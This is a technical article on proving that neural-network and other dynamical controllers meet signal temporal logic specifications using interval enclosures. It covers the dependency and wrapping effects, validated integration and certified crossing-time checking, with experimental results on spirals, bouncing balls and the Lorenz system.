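# Interval-based verification of temporal-logic specifications for neural-network controllers, and where loose bounds defeat it

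## Neural controllers, timed specifications and interval enclosures

Interval-based verification proves that a physical system controlled by a neural network will meet a timed requirement. A program computes boxes that provably contain every path the system can take from a whole range of starting states, then tests the boxes against the requirement. The requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about real-valued quantities over time, such as "within 5 seconds enter region A". The test ends in a proof if the boxes fit the true paths closely, but without an answer if they are much larger, so keeping them small is the method's main difficulty.

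Learned robot controllers are one reason people want such proofs. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), these controllers are hard to interpret, generalise poorly outside their training data, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Reward functions and demonstrations, the usual ways of conveying a task to a robot, give no guarantee against these problems, and neither can concisely express a task with several timed stages. Simulation helps, but each run tests only one starting state, and even a small range of starting states contains infinitely many.

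### The sampled closed loop

The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, obeys a differential equation

$$\dot x(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),$$

where the state $x$ is a list of numbers (for a car, position, heading and speed) and $u$ is the control input. The network $N$ reads the state at times $0, T, 2T$ and so on. After each reading it outputs $u_k = N(x(kT))$, and the actuators hold that value until the next reading, an arrangement that engineers call a zero-order hold. The loop is closed because the input changes the state that the network reads next. In the vehicle example of Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, the network takes four state variables, returns a force and a front-wheel angle, and acts every 0.25 seconds.

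The hold makes verification easier because $u$ does not change between readings. For one period, the system is therefore an ordinary differential equation with an unknown constant, and rigorous methods for such equations have existed since the 1960s. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates two steps. It first bounds the network's output over every state in the current enclosure, a computed set guaranteed to contain all the true values. It then carries the plant forward over one period, for every state in the enclosure and every input within the bounds, to get the enclosure for the next reading. Together, the enclosures form a reachable tube. Both steps can lose precision, because bounds on a network loosen from layer to layer, and putting the control in a separate box discards the information about which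 input belongs to which state.

### Signal temporal logic

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL. Its smallest formulas are predicates, inequalities of the form $\mu(x) \ge 0$ for some real-valued function $\mu$ of the state. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them in the ordinary way, and three operators with time windows refer to the future. At time $t$:

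- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that window.
- $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") holds if $\psi$ holds at some moment $t'$ in the window and $\varphi$ holds from $t$ up to $t'$.

"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually $\varphi$" is defined as "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" as "not eventually not $\varphi$". The time window matters in practice because an "eventually" without one puts no limit on the wait, as Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

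Take a car that has to pull into a bay past a parked van. Let $c$ be its clearance from the van in metres, and let $b$ be how far inside the bay it stands, also in metres and negative while it is outside. The requirement is to keep at least 1 metre from the van for 6 seconds, and within 4 seconds to be in the bay and then stay there for 2:

$$\varphi = G_{[0,6]}(c - 1 \ge 0)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,4]}\,G_{[0,2]}(b \ge 0).$$

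A weaker version with "until" requires the car to keep its distance only until it enters the bay, which must happen within 4 seconds: $(c - 1 \ge 0)\,U_{[0,4]}\,(b \ge 0)$.

The formula determines how much of the future a checker must compute. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) defines a formula's horizon as the shortest length of signal that is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. An upper bound on the horizon is the largest sum of the upper time limits of nested operators. The first half of $\varphi$ contributes 6 seconds and the second $4 + 2 = 6$, so the tube must cover 6 seconds, or 24 control periods of 0.25 seconds. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) refines this by working down the formula and computing a time window for each part. In its example, "always during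 $[0,a]$, if $y>0$ then $x>0$ within $[b,c]$", the values of $y$ matter only during $[0,a]$ and those of $x$ only during $[b,a+c]$. Enclosures are harder to keep tight over long horizons because errors from early steps feed into later ones.

A plain yes or no treats a car that clears the van's 1-metre zone by a centimetre like one that clears it by ten metres. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, replace the truth value with a signed number, the robustness $\rho$, in a reformulation of an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

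$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu \ge 0,\ t) &= \mu(x(t))\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\ t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \min_{t''\in[t,t')}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)
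\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that one run of the car gives these values at whole seconds (the true minimum and maximum range over all instants, but seven will do for a calculation by hand):

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c - 1$ (m) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ (m) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score for the "always" half is the smallest entry in the first row, 0.5. For the "eventually" half, the smallest values of $b$ over the 2-second stretches starting at seconds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −6, −4, −2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the score is the largest of these, 0.8. The score for "and" is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.8, so the run satisfies $\varphi$ with a margin of half a metre, set by the van at second 3. The "until" version also has a score of 0.5, obtained by counting second 4 as the arrival, where $b = 0.8$ and the smallest earlier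 margin is 0.5.

Donzé and Maler's paper shows that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness $r$, then every signal whose predicate values differ from the original's by less than $r$ at every moment also satisfies it. This guarantee doesn't cover delays. A car that gets deep into the bay just before the deadline can have high robustness and still fail if it is slightly delayed. Robustness also depends on units. Both predicates here are in metres, but a formula that mixed metres with metres per second would compare their values as if the units were the same.

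### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Sums and differences follow the rules $[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d]$ and $[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c]$, and a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Division also works if the divisor does not contain zero. Rigorous software rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up so that the result still contains the exact answer. Harapanahalli and colleagues left floating-point error to a future version of their 2023 toolbox, so its bounds are rigorous only up to rounding.

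*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses the standard term "inclusion function" for the rule a verifier needs. An inclusion function $[f]$ for a function $f$ takes a box of inputs and returns a box containing $f(x)$ for every $x$ in the input box. It is minimal if the returned box is always the smallest possible. The minimal inclusion function for a complicated function usually takes too much computation. If the function is a chain of simple operations, replacing each operation with its own inclusion function gives the natural inclusion function, which is easier to compute. It is sound, meaning that it never leaves out a true value, because the box returned at each step contains every value the operation could produce from the box it received.

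Sound does not mean tight. Let $x$ lie in $[0,1]$ and evaluate $x - x$. The subtraction rule gives

$$[0,1]-[0,1] = [0-1,\ 1-0] = [-1,1],$$

although the answer is 0 for every $x$. The rule subtracts any number in the first interval from any number in the second, and nothing in the calculation records that the two are the same number. This is the dependency problem.

The way a formula is written therefore affects the bound. On $[-1,1]$, Harapanahalli and colleagues get $[0,4]$ from $(x+1)^2$ and $[-1,4]$ from the equivalent $x^2+2x+1$. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives a worse case. On $[1,2]$, the expression $x/(1+x)$ evaluates to $[\tfrac13, 1]$, four times the width of the true range $[\tfrac12,\tfrac23]$, while $1 - 1/(1+x)$, in which $x$ occurs once, gives the true range exactly.

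Often no such rewriting is available, and the fallback is to split the input into pieces. If we split $[0,1]$ into $n$ equal parts, evaluating $x-x$ on each part gives $[-\tfrac1n,\tfrac1n]$, so the excess is inversely proportional to $n$. But for a fixed number of parts per variable, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and splitting each of four state variables into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes.

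### Proving that a box holds over a whole time step

With a differential equation, unlike a single formula, a verifier must bound a solution that it cannot write down. The bound must hold throughout each time step, not only at its end, because the car could otherwise clip the van between two checks. Validated integration solves this in two stages. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) labels them A and B and reports that apparently all validated solvers use them.

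Stage A guesses a generous box and proves the guess right. Let $U$ be the box of states at the start of the step, $h$ the length of the step and $B$ the guess. The test is whether

$$U + [0,h]\cdot f(B) \subseteq B.$$

This suffices because the equation can be written as $x(t) = x(0) + \int_0^t f(x(s))\,ds$, whose right-hand side maps curves to curves. If a curve stays in $B$, the values $f(x(s))$ lie in $f(B)$, so the map sends it to a curve in $U + [0,h]\cdot f(B)$, which lies in $B$ by the test. A fixed-point theorem then gives a curve that the map leaves unchanged, which is a solution. At every step, the STL checker in *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn, 2015) uses a proof of this kind that also shows the solution is unique.

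A small case can be done by hand. Take $\dot x = -x$ with $U = [1, 1.1]$ and $h = 0.1$, and guess $B = [0.8, 1.2]$. Then

$$[1,1.1] + [0,0.1]\cdot[-1.2,-0.8] = [1,1.1]+[-0.12,0] = [0.88,1.1],$$

which lies inside $B$. Every solution from $U$ therefore stays in $[0.88, 1.1]$ for the whole tenth of a second. With $h = 1$ no box passes the test at all, although the solutions do nothing more alarming than decay towards zero. The test can fail on a well-behaved system, and the solver then has to shorten its step.

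Stage B finds a tighter box for the end of the step. It expands the solution in powers of $h$ and uses the box from stage A only to bound the remainder, where a small factor multiplies it. To second order, the example gives $x(h) = x(0) - h\,x(0) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}x(\xi)$ for some unknown time $\xi$ within the step, so the remainder lies in $[0.0044, 0.0055]$. Collecting the first two terms into $0.9\,x(0)$ before evaluating gives the end box $[0.9044, 0.9955]$, almost exactly the true $[0.9048, 0.9953]$. Evaluated as written, with $x(0)$ appearing twice, the same expression gives $[0.8944, 1.0055]$. This box is 0.111 wide, although the true set has shrunk from width 0.1 to 0.09. Neher and colleagues note that the boxes widen in this way at every step of the first such method, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s.

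### The wrapping effect

In 1965, Moore also observed a second kind of overestimation, which rewriting formulas cannot remove. If a square with sides of length $s$ along the axes is turned by 45 degrees, its diagonals, of length $s\sqrt2$, lie along the axes. The smallest upright box around it therefore has sides of $s\sqrt2$ and twice the area. A solver that stores only upright boxes has to continue from this whole box, so after the next turn it needs a box of side $2s$. Each turn multiplies the width by $\sqrt2$, so after ten turns the box is $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$ times as wide as the original square, even though the square's size has not changed.

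Moore's test equation, $\dot x = y,\ \dot y = -x$, rotates its solutions rigidly about the origin. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, compute that a box of width 0.1 grows to width 1.6 after one full revolution in eight steps. Each step that turns the box by an angle $\theta$ multiplies its width by $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$. Shortening the step usually reduces numerical error, but here it makes the box grow more. Sixteen steps per revolution multiply the width by 72, compared with 16 for eight steps, and the factor per revolution approaches $e^{2\pi}$, about 535, as the steps get shorter.

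The first remedies let the box turn with the solutions. The solver stores the set as a matrix $A$ times an upright box, and each step of the dynamics multiplies $A$ and leaves the box unchanged. Only the small new error from each step still needs wrapping. This removes nearly all the excess for a pure rotation, but other systems stretch one direction more than another, and the parallelogram that $A$ describes becomes long and thin, with sharp corners. Rudolf Lohner's change of coordinates handles this by replacing $A$ at each step with a rotation obtained from a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular part. The set then always sits in a tilted rectangle whose longest side follows the parallelogram's longest edge. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* reports that experts regard this as the best technique against wrapping.

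Zhang and Yap ran Moore's example with Lohner-type propagation and with plain axis-aligned boxes, covering the rotated square with small boxes to a tolerance of 0.02. With Lohner-type propagation, 85 boxes were enough at each of nine checkpoints around the circle, while the number kept rising with axis-aligned propagation.

A tilted rectangle is still convex, but the set of true states may not be. Zhang and Yap take an example from Eijgenraam's thesis in which the equations $\dot x = 0,\ \dot y = x^2$ bend the line segment from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ into a parabola after one unit of time. Even with exact calculations, any convex set containing the parabola must also contain the midpoint between its two ends, which is about 0.62 away from the curve. Following the curve with many small boxes avoids this, but takes 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

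### From boxes to a verdict

Once it has a reachable tube, the checker evaluates the STL formula on boxes. Baird and colleagues do this by evaluating the robustness recursion with intervals instead of numbers. Each predicate gets an inclusion function, and min and max have minimal inclusion functions that act on each endpoint separately: $[\min]([a,b],[c,d]) = [\min(a,c),\ \min(b,d)]$, and likewise for max. The result is an interval, and their main theorem is that it contains the true robustness of every signal inside the tube. The verdict is True if the whole interval is at or above zero, False if the whole interval is below zero, and undefined otherwise. More recently, *pacSTL* (2025) has applied these interval semantics to reachable sets derived from data.

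In the car example, the numbers in the table can be treated as midpoints of enclosures. If every value is uncertain by 0.3 metres either way, the clearance half of the formula scores $[0.2, 0.8]$ and the bay half $[0.5, 1.1]$. Combining them with "and" gives $[0.2, 0.8]$, so the verdict is True for every path in the tube. If the uncertainty grows to 0.7 metres while the car and its true paths stay the same, the halves score $[-0.2, 1.2]$ and $[0.1, 1.5]$, and the formula scores $[-0.2, 1.2]$. This interval includes negative values, so it no longer proves that the formula holds.

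The looser calculation could not have returned False. The true robustness values are all positive here and lie in the interval however wide it gets, so its upper end cannot drop below zero. Overestimation only widens the interval, so it can make a True or False verdict undefined but can never change one into the other. The guarantee applies to the equations, which a real car obeys only approximately. Bartocci and colleagues even call complete formal verification of physical systems "impossible, if not meaningless" for lack of exact models.

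The formula can also add looseness. Suppose that $b$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and the requirement is that the car be in the bay or not in the bay, which is always true. The true robustness is the larger of $b$ and $-b$, which is never negative. But the interval rule computes $[\max]([-1,1],[-1,1]) = [-1,1]$, so the verdict is undefined. As with $x - x$, the rule treats the two occurrences of $b$ as independent. Baird and colleagues prove that the robustness interval is minimal when the formula contains no negation and every predicate is non-decreasing in the state and has a minimal inclusion function. Many realistic requirements do not meet these conditions.

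An undefined verdict does not always mean that the enclosure is loose. If some starting states lead the car safely into the bay and others lead it too close to the van, even the smallest possible tube gives an interval containing zero. Splitting the initial set can separate the two groups and also tightens the boxes, so a checker can try it without first determining the cause.

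## Certified checking of a rotating particle and a chaotic system

The effect of loose enclosures is easiest to see in systems without a neural network. Ishii and colleagues built their checker for plain differential equations, so its failures come only from the equations, the formula and the checker's own methods. For each predicate, the checker encloses the times at which the predicate switches between true and false. It uses these times, rather than a robustness interval, to work out whether the whole formula holds at time 0. Its verdicts "valid", "unsat" (unsatisfied) and "unknown" correspond to True, False and undefined. Ishii and colleagues regard the method as a variant of δ-complete checking, which answers only up to a chosen tolerance.

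The simpler of their two test systems is a particle that circles the origin, starting from $(1,0)$:

$$\dot x_1 = u\,x_1 - x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 + u\,x_2.$$

The constant $u$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The height of the particle is $x_2(t) = e^{ut}\sin t$, so the particle spirals outward if $u$ is positive and inward if it is negative. The simplest of the four formulas they test is

$$G_{[0,\tau]}\,F_{[0,6.284]}\,(x_2 \ge 1).$$

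The specification requires that, from any moment up to $\tau$, the particle reach height 1 within the next 6.284 time units, slightly more than a full turn of $2\pi$. Every outward spiral satisfies this and every inward spiral violates it. At $u = 0$ the particle touches height 1 once per turn without rising above it.

### Proving that a crossing happens exactly once

CAPD, a C++ library for computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems, computes the enclosures. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020) report in *CAPD::DynSys* that the library began in the early 1990s as a tool for proving that the Lorenz equations behave chaotically. One of its two most efficient ways to store a set around a point $x$ is $x + C r_0 + Q q$. The matrix $C$ carries the box of initial uncertainty, $r_0$, along with the flow, and only the box of later errors, $q$, sits in a tilted frame $Q$ like Lohner's. Kapela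 and colleagues say that the library handles many systems if the initial sets are not too big and the time span is not very long.

For any stretch of time, CAPD gives the checker a box that contains all the states in that stretch. The checker evaluates a predicate at time 0, finds the earliest time at which its value crosses zero, and records a small interval around that time. It then reverses the truth value and continues searching from there. If the interval contained no crossings or two, the truth values after it would be wrong, so the checker has to prove each time that it contains exactly one.

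The interval Newton operator supplies the proof. Let $g(t)$ be the predicate's value along a path, $T$ a time interval and $t_0$ a point in it. The operator is

$$N(T) = t_0 - \frac{g(t_0)}{g'(T)},$$

where $g'(T)$ is an interval containing every slope of $g$ on $T$. By the mean value theorem, any zero $t^*$ in $T$ equals $t_0 - g(t_0)/g'(s)$ for some $s$ in $T$, so it must lie in $N(T)$. If $g'(T)$ does not contain 0, then $g$ only rises or only falls, and a second zero is impossible. If in addition $N(T)$ lies strictly inside $T$, a zero must exist, because $g$ would reach zero before leaving $T$ even at its shallowest slope. The slopes come from the chain rule: the checker multiplies the predicate's gradient by the right-hand side of the differential equation, evaluating both over the box of states.

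For a case by hand, take $u = 0$ and ask when the particle rises past height 0.5. Then $g(t) = \sin t - 0.5$. On $T = [0.5, 0.55]$ with $t_0 = 0.5$, the value at $t_0$ is −0.0206 and the slopes lie between 0.852 and 0.878, so

$$N(T) = 0.5 + \frac{0.0206}{[0.852,\ 0.878]} \subseteq [0.5234,\ 0.5242].$$

This lies inside $T$, so there is exactly one crossing. The exact time is $\pi/6 \approx 0.5236$. If each coordinate of the state is uncertain by $\pm 0.01$, the same calculation gives about $[0.512, 0.536]$. The proof still succeeds, but the interval for the crossing time is 0.024 wide instead of 0.0007.

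The uncertainty in a crossing time is roughly the uncertainty in the predicate's value divided by the slope, which approaches zero near the top of the curve. If the level is 0.99 and the height is uncertain by 0.01, some paths in the enclosure cross the level twice and others barely touch it. When a path touches the level without crossing it, the slope is zero at the moment of contact. Every time interval around that moment therefore has a slope interval containing 0, and the test fails however tight the boxes are. The checker then cannot distinguish a touch from a near miss or a double crossing, so the search stops with an error and the verdict for the whole formula is "unknown".

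The implemented search first removes the initial part of the time interval that cannot contain a zero, using a form of division that works even when the slope interval contains 0. It then applies the Newton test to a small interval around the earliest remaining time, inflating the result by 1% after each failed attempt. If the attempts stop converging, it reports an error. Convergence is quadratic at a clean crossing, so most of the computing time goes into integrating the differential equation.

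### Combining the crossing times

The search gives the checker a list of the stretches of time during which each predicate holds. The checker then evaluates the formula from the predicates upward, following the method of Maler and Nickovic but with a small interval in place of each start and end time. It takes the complement of a list for "not" and the union of two lists for "or". For $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, it intersects each stretch of $\varphi$ with each stretch of $\psi$, moves the start of the overlap back by $b$ and its end back by $a$, and intersects the result with the same stretch of $\varphi$ again. For "eventually", it only does the shift.

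Ishii and colleagues illustrate this with a clock, $x(t) = t$, and the formula $F_{[0,2\pi]}(\cos x < 0 \wedge \sin x < 0)$. The cosine is negative from a time in $[1.57, 1.58]$ to one in $[4.71, 4.72]$, and the sine from a time in $[3.14, 3.15]$ to one in $[6.28, 6.29]$. Both are therefore negative from a time in $[3.14, 3.15]$ to one in $[4.71, 4.72]$. The shift moves the start back by $2\pi$, past time 0, so the "eventually" formula holds from time 0 until some time in $[4.71, 4.72]$. Because it holds at time 0, the verdict is "valid". In general, the verdict is "unsat" if the first stretch on which the formula holds definitely begins after time 0, or if there is no such stretch, and "unknown" if time 0 falls inside the interval that encloses the first start.

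Overlapping intervals can leave a formula undecided even after every crossing proof has succeeded. In the clock example, the formula $F_{[0,c]}\,\neg(x < 1 \vee x > 1)$ requires $x$ to equal 1 at some time up to $c$. The first predicate stops holding at time 1 and the second starts holding at time 1. Suppose the enclosures of these two times are $[0.95, 1.1]$ and $[0.9, 1.05]$. If the first predicate ends before the second begins, the negation is true in the gap between them. If the second begins first, there is no gap. The enclosures allow both orders, so the checker cannot reach a verdict.

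Some of these failures are avoidable. For $c < 0.9$ the formula is false in either order, so a checker that tried both orders would return "unsat". Ishii and colleagues left this branching to future work, so some of their "unknown" verdicts come from the implementation rather than the width of the enclosures. Wright and Stark (2020), in *Technical Report*, instead mark only the doubtful times as unknown and continue.

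### A thousand spirals at a time

For the rotating particle, Ishii and colleagues ran the checker 1,000 times for each setting, each time drawing $u$ at random from $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Some settings used the exact value of $u$, and others used an interval around it of total width 0.000002 or 0.002. The longer formulas require the particle to pass through additional stages in order during a turn, such as reaching height −1 within half a turn of reaching height 1. Each cell gives the number of valid, unsat and unknown verdicts.

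| Predicates in formula | τ = 100, exact | τ = 100, width 0.000002 | τ = 10, width 0.002 | τ = 100, width 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 / 493 / 0 | 483 / 508 / 9 | 270 / 470 / 260 | 0 / 462 / 538 |
| 2 | 485 / 515 / 0 | 353 / 505 / 142 | 86 / 493 / 421 | 0 / 463 / 537 |
| 3 | 482 / 518 / 0 | 346 / 498 / 156 | 84 / 0 / 916 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 5 | 490 / 510 / 0 | 352 / 477 / 171 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

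The checker decided every run with exact parameters, including those with $u$ close to zero. With a width of 0.002 and $\tau = 100$, it proved none of the outward spirals valid, even for the one-predicate formula.

Loose bounds cause almost all of these 538 unknown verdicts. An interval of width 0.002 contains both outward and inward spirals only if its midpoint lies within 0.001 of zero, which happens in about 1 run in 100. A perfect checker would therefore have returned "unknown" in about 10 of 1,000 runs. At $\tau = 10$, there were 260 unknown verdicts, and a perfect checker would again have returned about 10.

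Almost all the losses are on the valid side. An inward spiral never reaches height 1, so the checker only has to show that no crossing occurs. An outward spiral crosses that height twice per turn, which makes 6 crossings within the formula's horizon at $\tau = 10$ and 34 at $\tau = 100$, and a single failed proof spoils the run. Later crossings are also harder to prove because the boxes are wider. An uncertainty of 0.001 either way in $u$ makes the particle's distance from the origin uncertain by 1.6% after 16 time units and by 11% after 106. The first crossing is also hard when $u$ is small, because the path is then nearly tangent to the line at height 1. At $u = 0.01$, the first peak is only 0.016 above that line.

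Larger formulas require proving more crossings, but which predicates they contain matters as much as how many. The two-predicate formula uses only heights 1 and −1, which inward spirals never reach, and its unsat count is still 463 even for the widest interval and the longer horizon. The three-predicate formula adds height 0, which every spiral crosses twice per turn, and the unsat count drops to zero. This can't be the whole explanation, since 84 outward spirals still passed at $\tau = 10$.

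Combining the times also starts to fail as formulas grow. With the narrower interval and $\tau = 100$, all 9 unknown verdicts for one predicate came from the crossing search. For two predicates, 26 came from the search and 116 came from either combining the times or the final test at time 0.

Splitting the parameter interval should recover most of the lost verdicts. An interval of width 0.002 divides into 1,000 pieces of width 0.000002, and at that width only 9 runs in 1,000 were undecided for the one-predicate formula. A valid run took about half a second per predicate at $\tau = 100$, so checking all the pieces would take about nine minutes. Splitting is therefore practical for one uncertain parameter, but not for several.

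### Bouncing balls

*Monitoring Bounded LTL Properties Using Interval Analysis* (Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn, 2015) describes an earlier version of the checker that also handles hybrid systems, whose state can jump as well as change continuously. The main example is a ball that bounces on a table moving up and down, losing a tenth of its speed relative to the table at each bounce. The formula requires that, at any time in the first 10 units, the ball will rise above height 2 within the next 5. The experiment again used 1,000 runs per setting, with random starting heights between 2 and 7.

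Exact starting heights gave 330 valid verdicts, 670 unsat and none unknown. An interval of width 0.01 for the height gave 87 valid, 10 unsat and 903 unknown. Exact heights with the first window extended from 10 to 100 time units gave 186 valid, 20 unsat and 794 unknown. All the unknown verdicts came from the search for crossing times, which in this version also has to locate each bounce. Most of the undecided runs fell into Zeno behaviour, in which the bounces come closer and closer together. An exact starting point therefore does not prevent unknown verdicts in a chaotic system over a long horizon, because rounding errors alone supply the initial uncertainty.

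Ishii and Goldsztejn's (2017) follow-up tool, *HySIA*, reduces the wrapping effect at the bounces. It treats the flow before a bounce, the bounce and the flow after it as a single function, and encloses the result in a tilted box. For a ball on a moving table, it could follow 1,433 bounces, compared with 24 for a method using upright boxes. But when Ishii and Goldsztejn repeated the two harder experiments with a different air-resistance constant, 867 and 849 verdicts were still unknown. The tighter sets allowed much longer simulations but did little to reduce the number of unknown verdicts, probably because near-tangent contacts and crowded bounces make the crossing proofs fail even when wrapping is under control. The tool is also still sensitive to small uncertainties. In a three-dimensional example where gravity pulls a ball back onto a sphere, an uncertainty of $\pm 10^{-8}$ in the starting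 height cut the number of bounces it could follow from 554 to 86.

The 2015 experiments show why the uniqueness proofs are useful. Ishii and colleagues compared their checker with dReal, a solver that checks conditions only to within a tolerance, here 0.001, on a ball that comes close to the table at a shallow angle. Their checker proved that the first contact occurs. dReal returned two possible contacts, and the second seemed to be an artifact of relaxing the contact condition by the tolerance.

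In another test, between 2 and 8 aircraft had to keep a minimum separation while converging on a circle, staying there and leaving again. All 40 runs, from exact random starting points and with a horizon of 30 time units, were valid, so size alone did not prevent a verdict in these conditions. The average time rose from 0.5 seconds for 2 aircraft, with 10 variables and 5 predicates, to 98 seconds for 8, with 34 variables and 44 predicates.

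### The Lorenz system and the comparison with Breach

The second system in the main paper is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos:

$$\dot x_1 = u_1(x_2 - x_1),\quad \dot x_2 = x_1(u_2 - x_3) - x_2,\quad \dot x_3 = x_1x_2 - u_3x_3.$$

Every run started from $(15, 15, 36)$, with exact parameters drawn at random from within 1 of $(10, 28, 2.5)$. Seen in the coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$, the path swings around on the negative side for a while, then on the positive side. The formula concerns the switch:

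$$G_{[0,15]}\Big(x_1 \le -15 \ \Rightarrow\ F_{[0.5,5]}\,G_{[0,1]}\big((x_1-10)^2 + (x_2-10)^2 < 150\big)\Big).$$

Whenever $x_1$ is −15 or less during the first 15 time units, the path must, between 0.5 and 5 time units later, enter a disc on the positive side and stay there for 1 time unit. Of 1,000 runs, 566 were valid, 413 unsat and 21 unknown. Valid runs took 9.2 seconds on average.

This formula's horizon is $15 + 5 + 1 = 21$ time units, close to the limit of the method. At the central parameter values, the width of CAPD's enclosure blows up after about 25 time units and the integration fails. Ishii and colleagues attribute the 21 unknown verdicts to coarse enclosures.

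They attribute the blow-up to the difficulty of following a chaotic system in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. But Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, found that 16 digits are enough for accurate solutions up to about time 40. They solved the equations with more than 400 digits and found that errors grow on average by a factor of about $10^{0.4}$ per time unit. At that rate, an error of $10^{-16}$ reaches only about $10^{-6}$ by time 25. The comparison is approximate because they used a $u_3$ of 8/3 instead of 2.5, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from the enclosure method, which must allow for the worst combination of errors at every step. CAPD also offers arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Each additional digit lets the best possible ordinary solver follow the solution for about 2.5 more time units. An interval solver should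 also be able to follow it for longer, though the arithmetic would be slower.

Ishii and colleagues also checked both systems with Breach, a tool that checks STL formulas on ordinary numerical simulations without error bounds. Breach took less than 0.01 seconds per problem, roughly a thousandth of the time the certified Lorenz check took, but for each system it returned "unsat" on a problem that the interval checker proved "valid". For the rotating particle, this happened at $u = 0.001$, where the first peak clears height 1 by only 0.0016 and stays above it for about 0.11 time units, so a small numerical error is enough to change the answer. For the Lorenz system, it happened at the central parameters because the simulated path had departed from the true one.

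Breach also computes robustness, and its low value for the rotating particle was a warning that the verdict might be unreliable. Robustness is a poor safeguard in the Lorenz case because it measures only the margin of the simulated path, and the true path has diverged from it. Rounding is probably not the main cause of that divergence. Kehlet and Logg state that any standard solver can produce accurate Lorenz solutions up to time 25, which suggests that more careful settings could have given Breach the right path over the 21 units it needed. Unlike the interval checker, however, an ordinary simulation does not prove that its settings were careful enough.

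Each certified Lorenz verdict covers a single path, from one starting point with one set of parameters. Ishii and colleagues warn that their checker is guaranteed to succeed only when the sets of initial states and parameters are small enough, particularly in nonlinear systems. These sets would have to be very small here, because at the growth rate Kehlet and Logg measured, a small initial difference grows by a factor of roughly $10^8$ over 21 time units. Ishii and colleagues therefore propose, among other uses, running the checker inside statistical methods that sample the parameters. The 566 valid runs support an estimate of how often the formula holds for parameters in the box, but they do not prove that it holds throughout any region of the box.

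## Checking up to a tolerance: δ-perturbation and robustness margins

When the rotating particle touches height 1 without rising above it, the crossing-time checker can only return "unknown", no matter how much precision it uses. Another family of tools avoids that verdict by checking a slightly relaxed version of the problem. The user sets the amount of relaxation with a tolerance δ.

### Why exact checking is impossible

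A program that receives a real number as a stream of increasingly accurate approximations can never confirm that the number is exactly zero, because however many zeros have arrived after the decimal point, the next digit may be different. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, call this kind of undecidability a misleading measure of how hard control problems are, because engineers solve such problems only up to some error.

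Even when all numbers are exact, no algorithm can decide every formula that contains the sine function. Since $\sin(\pi x) = 0$ exactly when $x$ is an integer, a formula with sines can express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, restored decidability by confining every variable to a bounded interval and allowing a small error in one of the two answers. Their definition of the error starts from a formula $\varphi$ with every "not" pushed down to the inequalities, so that "not $t > 0$" becomes $-t \ge 0$. The δ-weakening $\varphi^\delta$ replaces each $t > 0$ by $t > -\delta$ and each $t \ge 0$ by $t \ge -\delta$. An equation $f = 0$ becomes $|f| \le \delta$. Any assignment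 that satisfies $\varphi$ also satisfies $\varphi^\delta$, but the converse can fail.

The δ-decision theorem states that for every δ > 0 there is an algorithm that takes any bounded sentence $\varphi$ and correctly returns one of two answers:

- **false**: $\varphi$ is false.
- **δ-true**: $\varphi^\delta$ is true.

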